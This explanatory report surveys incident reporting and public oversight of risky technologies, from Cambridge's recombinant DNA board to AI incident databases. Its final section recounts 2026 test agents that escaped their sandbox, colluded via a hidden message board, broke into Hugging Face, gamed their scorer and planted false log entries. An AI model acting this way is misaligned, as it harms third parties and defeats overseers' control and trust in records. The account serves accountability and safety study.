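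It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. After 1979 the NRC tightened its rules, and companies retrained operators and improved control rooms. Companies also earn more when their plants run without interruption. Every American nuclear power company belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits any safety culture to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find the faults in particular plants. That claim is just as hard to test. It would be useful to compare plants' INPO grades with what later happened at them, but independent researchers would need access to the grades.

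## Recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts: a citizens' board, 1976–77

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Biologists hoped to use this method to study genes and make drugs such as insulin, but some feared that an altered bacterium might infect laboratory workers and spread a new disease. Nobody knew what such an accident would look like because none had ever happened, whereas everybody in the disputes over nuclear power had a rough idea of what a serious accident would involve.

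Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists suspected it might cause cancer in people. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a colleague telephoned to object, and Berg later dropped the plan. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment until they could meet to discuss them, and everyone complied.

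The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They agreed that the research should go ahead, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous work. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

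The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research with NIH funding, so a company spending its own money could ignore them.

### What Asilomar left out

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, acknowledges that critics have faulted the conference for ignoring biological weapons, genetic screening, gene therapy and the environmental effects of modified crops. He replies that these were still far off, and that three days were barely enough for the immediate question of whether the experiments were safe. The historian Susan Wright argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses out of the discussion. Her remarks appear in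 *Spineless again*, a blog post by the campaign group Biosafety Now.

Berg's defence is convincing on gene therapy, which was years away. It is weaker on industry, since Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, before the conference. It is also weak on weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have explained that danger, but he was not at the conference.

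The people who would live or work near the laboratories were not represented at Asilomar either. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there and sent an open letter demanding public participation. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later compared the resulting guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

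Berg believes that Asilomar won the public's trust because scientists raised the alarm about their own work and let reporters watch them argue. That trust did not last long in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT.

### Harvard's laboratory and the council hearings

In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting about its plan to build a P3 laboratory in the classified section of a local newspaper. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston area's rules on recombinant DNA, notes that the advertisement described renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe a later review. In June a weekly paper ran a cover story, which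 reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing crowds and television cameras. Vellucci demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no honest scientist could give. His better question was why Harvard should do this work in one of the country's most densely populated cities instead of in a remote P4 laboratory.

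*The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), from the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, includes recordings that show how badly the two sides understood each other. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose own research was at stake, told the council that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. When councillor David Clem asked what he would do if one did, Ptashne answered that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and Clem told him that he had not answered the question. Clem later explained that he knew he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the safety rules had been made. He objected that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it.

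King said that people in his own laboratory got sick and that staff poured untreated salmonella down the drain. This was a sort of error report, made in public and without any protection. He recalls that for some years afterwards, colleagues he knew well walked past him without saying hello.

Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop almost every experiment in his department, including ones nobody considered dangerous. The council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by another three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

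### How the board worked

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan rejected this too, because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject but had not made up their minds.

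He therefore picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor now in business, and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. Not all were neutral. Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People. The acting health commissioner, whom Sullivan named chair, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

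Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and building plans, take questions from residents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. Its role counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder because it advised the health commissioner but could not approve or forbid anything, and the council made the decision.

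The board met for over four months and heard 75 hours of testimony, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People. The witnesses included NIH officials, famous supporters of the research, and laboratory technicians. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, compares the board to a jury hearing both sides.

In comments that accompany the article, Krimsky describes how board members without training in genetics could test the experts' claims. They asked what each assurance was based on, and often it was an analogy, a deduction from evolutionary theory or an extrapolation from very little data. Some also doubted that a safety test under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. This kind of questioning requires patience more than expertise, although it helped that the board could ask one biologist about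 the weaknesses in another's argument.

In its report of December 1976, the board agreed that the research could proceed, but with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council made these law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, after a rival proposal from Vellucci had failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added the following to the federal guidelines:

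- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its internal biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider from the community, whom the city's health board would approve.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria as well as a P3 laboratory.
- Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
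- They had to try to find out whether the organisms were surviving inside laboratory workers, for instance in the gut.
- They had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it to the health commissioner.

The ordinance banned the more hazardous experiments. It also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the facility. These rules covered private companies as well as universities.

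The city could demand information and shut down a laboratory, which gave it more power over Harvard than the NTSB has over the FAA. But the ordinance did not protect a technician who reported a violation, so staff had as much reason to keep quiet as the waterworks operator facing an inspectorate.

The board also wanted the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and to keep a register of everyone working with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could detect diseases that took years to appear. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

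### Effects on research and business

Many scientists had dreaded public involvement. Sidney Udenfriend, who ran a drug company's research institute and sat on the NIH's advisory committee, warned that if non-scientists could question one area of research, they would go on to question others.

The rules did cause some delay. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or travel to laboratories in other states. Walter Gilbert of Harvard went as far as Porton Down, the British biological warfare centre, to clone genes. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unmoved and wrote that if scientists lacked bacteria safe enough for their experiments, that was a reason to create some.

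These delays did not last, because the NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. The zoologist Matthew Cobb says on the Distillations podcast that Harvard never used its planned laboratory for recombinant DNA and turned it into offices. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board had already won praise in 1977 from scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, including Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who had opposed the research.

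The city's oversight nearly lapsed after press attention faded. By 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to act, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. Scheffler found that a company, Biogen, helped to revive them. Biogen wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT, and preferred a city that had already debated the research to neighbouring ones where a debate might start at any time. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci against, to pass a revised ordinance that also covered manufacturing. Companies had to share the cost of an enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

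Fourteen months later, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president had to answer pointed questions from city officials and took water samples from the sewers himself. Officials could question the company over an error that had hurt nobody, a kind of accountability that residents near Reagan National Airport never had. The company still opened its pilot factory in 1983, and Vellucci, who by then liked the tax revenue, attended the ribbon-cutting.

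Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city began to consider a ban, and the company gave up. It opened in Boston after another dispute and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the industry's trade association was recommending Cambridge's rules as a model.

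Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry because banks and investors could rely on them. The rules did not prevent the industry from growing, and Cambridge now has more than 250 biotechnology companies. But the universities would have attracted companies anyway, and the industry also grew quickly in California, where companies sought out towns with lenient rules.

Companies liked the rules partly because they reduced the public's role. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, and it got an annual inspection instead. The trade association's model ordinance likewise gave decisions to a local health board instead of a public hearing. Residents may not mind having a smaller role. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that they feel protected and that recent disputes over new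 laboratories have been about nuisances and housing. The department is not a neutral judge, however, because it is partly responsible for the oversight.

### The hazards that never appeared

The obvious objection to the exercise is that nothing terrible happened. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an article from the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, says the fears voiced there appear to have been greatly overstated. The extra precautions cannot explain much of this safety record, because the NIH loosened its guidelines and the hazards still did not appear.

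The Cambridge board probably did not prevent any disease, and its rules took up some scientists' time for little benefit. But this does not show that lay people judged badly. Biologists had raised the fears, and in 1976 they knew no better than the board whether those fears were justified. The board allowed the research when a ban was a real possibility, and asked for information that would have revealed any problem.

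Other cities may not be able to repeat what Cambridge did. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought its success depended on conditions that rarely occur together: the city manager chose members without ties to the universities, and some local scientists were willing to contradict their colleagues in public. Park and Thacher also regretted that the board never discussed who would profit from genetic engineering or what people would use it for. The board conceded that these questions were important but said they were beyond its remit. The scientists at Asilomar had not addressed them either.

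### "GM Nation?": a consultation without power

In 2003 Britain involved far more people but gave them less influence. The government was deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" and promised to take the public's views into account along with those of its experts, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). An independent steering board organised the debate, which included 675 public meetings and drew more than 36,000 written responses over six weeks that summer, according to The Independent's *GM crops?* (2003).

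The official report concluded that more than four in five participants opposed GM crops, and over half said that nobody should ever grow them. But people with strong opinions are more likely to take part in such discussions. When the independent evaluators surveyed the public, they found 36% opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to press reports in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

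The organisers had foreseen this problem and held separate, closed discussion groups as a check. They claimed that these groups showed the wider public did not have completely different values from the activists. The Open University's teaching material on the debate cites a letter to *Nature* by Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, who thought flaws in the exercise undermined its conclusions. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that the evaluators themselves called the debate an important experiment that had overstated the strength of opposition. They still found almost three opponents for every supporter, so the debate was right that opponents outnumbered supporters.

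In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, but not GM beet or oilseed rape. The maize's manufacturer abandoned it within weeks, blaming the conditions attached. The government's decision matched its own field trials, in which the GM beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than conventional crops and the GM maize had been better. Since the trials alone could have led to the same decision, it is hard to say whether the 36,000 responses changed anything.

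The nine people on the Cambridge board were no more statistically representative than the participants in "GM Nation?", and neither group had formal power. But participants in "GM Nation?" could mostly just state an opinion, while the board had months to question witnesses and a specific decision to advise on. The council could also act on the board's advice at once.

### Laboratory accidents today

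The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires all recombinant DNA work in the city to follow the NIH guidelines. The 2024 edition of the guidelines gives institutions 30 days to report a significant accident or illness to the NIH, but they must report immediately if a spill clearly exposes someone in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 or higher, on the four-level scale that replaced P1 to P4. Separate federal rules require laboratories to immediately report any release of the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. Institutions are responsible for all these reports, but they cannot report accidents that their staff have not disclosed.

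Vijayan (2025), in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, interviewed fifteen people who worked with infectious agents at biosafety level 2 and five people from commercial aviation. Only two of the fifteen said their managers encouraged them to report incidents. One worked somewhere with no reporting system, and the other twelve said people reported only serious events. They feared blame, seeming clumsy or losing their jobs, and they disliked the paperwork. Some said reports only led to more rules.

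One interviewee described a colleague who took samples of HIV out of a freezing tank without goggles. The vials burst and drops went into the colleague's eyes. The colleague feared a scolding and told the supervisor only after a lot of persuasion. Another worker felt a needle scratch a finger while handling dengue virus. The glove had a hole but the skin looked intact, so the worker did not report the incident, although the laboratory's protocol required it.

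Vijayan interviewed only fifteen people, whom she found through her own network, so her study cannot show how common such silence is. She also asked laboratory workers whether they were afraid to report, but asked aviation workers how their industry overcame that fear, which made a contrast between the two groups more likely. Still, the interviews suggest that some of these laboratory workers knew they should report and decided not to. The American hospital reviews could not show this because they relied on administrators' answers.

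The aviation workers remembered behaving similarly. One recalled that in the early 1990s, air traffic controllers would say nothing about a serious incident for 30 days, because the radar and voice tapes were recycled after that. They called this the "30-day club". The workers said it took 15 to 20 years to make just culture a normal and legally required part of aviation. One laboratory supervisor established it in one team in two or three years, but even there people tended to report only the worst accidents.

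Vijayan recommends that laboratories adopt a just culture, and that they collect reports and turn them into training instead of investigating every incident. Macrae, who wanted fewer reports and more investigation, would probably object. A laboratory that receives hardly any reports needs more of them, but one of Vijayan's examples supports Macrae. Senior staff in one laboratory had been teaching newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye instead of weighing them to check that they balanced. When the centrifuge exploded, colleagues blamed the last person to use it. The laboratory then introduced a booking system, which only a few people used.

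## Public databases of AI incidents

Reporting systems in cockpits, hospitals and laboratories depend on insiders who admit what went wrong, but outsiders began recording AI failures without waiting for developers to help.

Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. The founders gathered some early entries by searching Google and reading promising links from the first three pages of results. The database opened in 2020.

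Two other collections cover much of the same material. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts submissions from anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an automated monitor of world news.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the events | Editors and members of the public | Members of the public and others who submit them | Software that scans the news |
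| Who decides what goes in | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents and controversies | Actual harm ("incidents") and possible harm ("hazards") |

These definitions are loose. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point out that AIAAIC lists a complaint that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' pictures, which some people would not call an incident. By its own account, the AI Incident Database lacks definitions as clear as aviation's, so its editors work from a growing set of rules.

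### From a news story to an entry

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been circulating AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The story reached the press and became Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database.

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Under the database's current guide, an editor checks the submitted text against the original and decides whether it describes an event or only an "issue", a hazard that has not yet caused an event. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the story to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor creates a new entry and fills in the date, the people harmed, and the organisations that developed and deployed the system. One editor says that finding the date of the first harm and the name of the developer can take a long time.

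Nobody could identify the developer or deployer of the AI tool that made the images in Incident 597. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the collected articles report that a parent wrote to other parents asking them to demand a better response, the school promised to educate students about the misuse of AI, and the police opened an investigation but recovered no images. The entry is a good record of how the town reacted, but a software company that wanted to prevent a repeat would learn almost nothing from it, because it does not explain which tool made the images or why the tool allowed it.

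The OECD's monitor processes news stories without a human editor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles about the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then checks the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among them. Another model writes the summary and looks for duplicates. The system keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

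The monitor's automated labels can be questionable. It classed a global communications outage as an AI incident, even though its entry included the company's denial that AI was the cause. Another entry covers a warning by international officials, including OECD officials, that AI may widen economic inequality.

### Why the counts are hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which searches in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, the last numbered 1618.

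Some of this growth may reflect how much time a few people have to submit incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by *The Guardian*. A chatbot that misleads farmers in rural India is therefore much less likely to get an entry than one that misleads people in New York.

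Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that calculating a rate of harm requires both the number of harms and the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. Nobody knows the second number for most uses of AI.

Suppose journalists find 100 cases of harmful medical advice from chatbots in a year when people ask chatbots 10 million medical questions. The next year they find 200 cases, but people ask 30 million questions. The rate has fallen by a third, from 10 cases per million questions to about 6.7, but a reader who saw only the number of cases could conclude that asking a chatbot had become riskier.

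The calculation also depends on journalists finding the same share of cases each year. If they found one in ten the first year and one in twenty the second, the true totals would be 1,000 and 4,000, and the rate would have risen from 100 per million to about 133. The 55% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database in 2025 is compatible with either a falling or a rising rate.

Self-driving cars are the main exception. In the United States, companies have to report crashes to the road safety regulator, and the distance the cars have driven is known, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies or years. A company that drives mostly on easy roads will still look safer than one that drives in crowded cities, but people can check for that difference.

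Hospitals track harm more closely than most other users of AI, but even there it is unclear which denominator to use when calculating the rate of AI-related harm. During one patient's stay, software might produce hundreds of risk scores, of which doctors see a few and act on one. Santoro notes that the denominator could be every output, every decision that AI assisted, or every patient whose care involved AI. Each gives a different rate for the same harm. Counting assisted decisions seems the most useful, but most electronic health records do not show which decisions AI assisted.

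### Whether companies acknowledge the incidents

A public database could still help hold companies accountable if its entries made them explain themselves. Those explanations might appear in the reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports must cover anything a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them.

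Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's main filings for the following 12 months. They could identify only seven of the incidents in the filings. Four were described specifically, while the other three appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation.

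For another 278 incidents, the company had warned only in general terms about a similar technology or a similar kind of harm. The warning matched both in only 84 of these. An investor might read that AI could produce inaccurate results without learning that it already had. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosures they had missed.

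The incidents that did appear tended to have cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. Severe incidents were not detectably more likely to appear than minor ones, but seven cases are far too few to rule out a difference.

This does not show that companies broke the law, because an incident can be terrible for the person harmed and still be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The study also left out press releases and company blogs, where some companies may have said more. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the result mostly describes a few very large firms.

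A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), used a more lenient standard: whether companies had warned investors about the general type of risk. It combined all three databases, for a total of 9,001 incidents, and used language models to compare them with companies' filings. For half of the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings before and after, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents.

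The share of incidents with no matching warning in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the improvement did not extend to harms to society in general. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that kind of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

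Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the harms companies disclose are those that can cost them money, and that harms to the public seldom give any one person grounds to sue. They inferred this because they could not observe the costs directly, but it fits the pattern in the smaller study.

Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 news reports, looking for public responses of any kind. The database's editors had been trying since 2023 to tag official responses from developers and deployers, and had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Only five of these reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, or quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often by blaming someone else.

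After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post about learning from the episode. After a security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, the robot's operator issued a "field incident report". Richards and colleagues found that the official responses expressed an intention to improve but did not say what the companies had learned or would do differently.

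Richards and colleagues found no sign that accountability is more likely when everyone knows who is responsible. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the deployer, mostly deepfakes, were about three times as common among those with responses as in the database overall. In those cases the response came from other people, who often demanded new laws because they had nobody to sue. The victim's identity may also matter. Microsoft, for example, opened an investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation.

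These comparisons rest on a small number of cases, which a few editors chose and tagged. They are better evidence of how companies behave when a story becomes public than of how they behave in general. Still, it is clearly a problem that editors can name a company in an entry but cannot require it to respond.

### What news reports leave out

Journalists can usually find out who was hurt, but rarely why the software failed. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), who edit the database, accept that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

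Richards and colleagues illustrate what investigators can add with a study by Carl Macrae, the psychologist who criticised hospitals for collecting too many reports. Macrae examined the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could do this because official accident investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most AI incidents. The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation's archive, but they had no equivalent of the NTSB to supply it with reports.

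The databases also contain few near misses, because a mistake that someone catches in time rarely makes the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

News reports also miss incidents that never become known outside the company. After an OpenAI security test led to a break-in at another AI company in the summer of 2026, developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

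McGregor admits that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own records as he had hoped. He blames legal liability. A victim's lawyer would want an honest account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Governments find it politically difficult to collect data that would expose powerful companies to more lawsuits.

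He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where people are used to sharing information. This is realistic and might prevent some repeat failures within each company. But it gives up much of the database's original purpose, since other companies would not learn from the failures and the people harmed would not hear about them.

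### Reports from users and the public

The alternative is to collect more reports from people who don't work for the developers. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when harm is spread thinly across many people, a developer may have no way to detect it unless those affected report it. Human reports matter for technical faults too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

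In a memo on New York's new law on advanced AI, Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting along the whole chain of companies and people who put a model to use. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers cannot monitor how these models are used, so a reporting duty that falls only on them will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang also want cheaper reporting and clear standards for managing conflicts of interest, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

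New York's law provides for reports from the public, but only about the most serious incidents. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to its monitor.

Anyone could submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but four people supplied about half of the reports, so opening a form to everyone is not enough to get broad public participation. Someone refused a job interview, for example, may not report it because they don't know that software made the decision. If many more people did report, somebody would have to sort mistaken complaints from real failures. Hospitals have already found that they can easily receive more reports than their staff can investigate.

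A specialised reporting channel may work better. ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, has one for errors involving medical AI. A nurse who reports directly can describe the patient's condition and what the software recommended, which a journalist might never find out. But the nurse first has to know that AI played a part, and the patient's record often won't show it.

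## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: what was disclosed, when and by whom

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for others to use. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not told these agents to attack anyone and did not know about the break-in for a week.

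Most public information about the break-in comes from the victim, from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI invited in. No one could have uncovered the break-in through the public databases of AI incidents.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied some private data. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

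The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents in an ExploitGym test; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
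| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service; it tightens security and restarts its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing whose AI was responsible, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder got any OpenAI data |
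| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face made the break-in public, and OpenAI first got in touch as a worried customer. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew the truth, but it probably could not have kept quiet for long, because when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, investigators there had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

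OpenAI (2026) mentioned outside advisers and its own safety committee, but no public authority, in its statement of 21 July and later updates. It may have told an authority privately, though California's law on reporting AI incidents did not require it to, apparently because nobody was physically hurt.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. Staff saw the agents' message board in May and again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. The FAA had the same problem before the collision near Washington. The June alert is harder to excuse, because the staff who answered it worked out which test the activity came from and that the agents were using a message board, yet still advised that the test could continue.

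OpenAI became more candid over time. In its July statement, it credited its own security team with discovering the activity and left out the earlier sightings. A week later, the *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In its 37-page August report, OpenAI gave the earlier dates and conceded that some of the signals could have triggered a faster response. It still omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

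### What METR could examine

The outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR had just called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to the news site The Decoder.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

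The outsiders found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the code, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack was no use to them even for cheating. These findings corrected OpenAI's first public account, given in July, that the agents were after test solutions.

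At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted while experimenting with ways to disguise their cheating. The false entries METR found were small and easy to spot. Still, investigators of future incidents may not be able to trust records of an AI system's actions if the system had a chance to alter them.

The investigation was originally planned for two days and covered about 285 transcripts. METR noted in its drafts that its evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it far more material. The investigators still could not run the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. METR warns that these agents made mistakes that people did not catch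 for some time.

METR carefully studied how the agents behaved, but it did not conduct an inquiry into OpenAI. For accountability, what the investigation left out matters more than what it covered. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The dates excluded the sighting in late May and the week after 13 July, when agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems. The June alert fell within the period, but the questions did not cover how OpenAI handled it. They also did not cover the quality of the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

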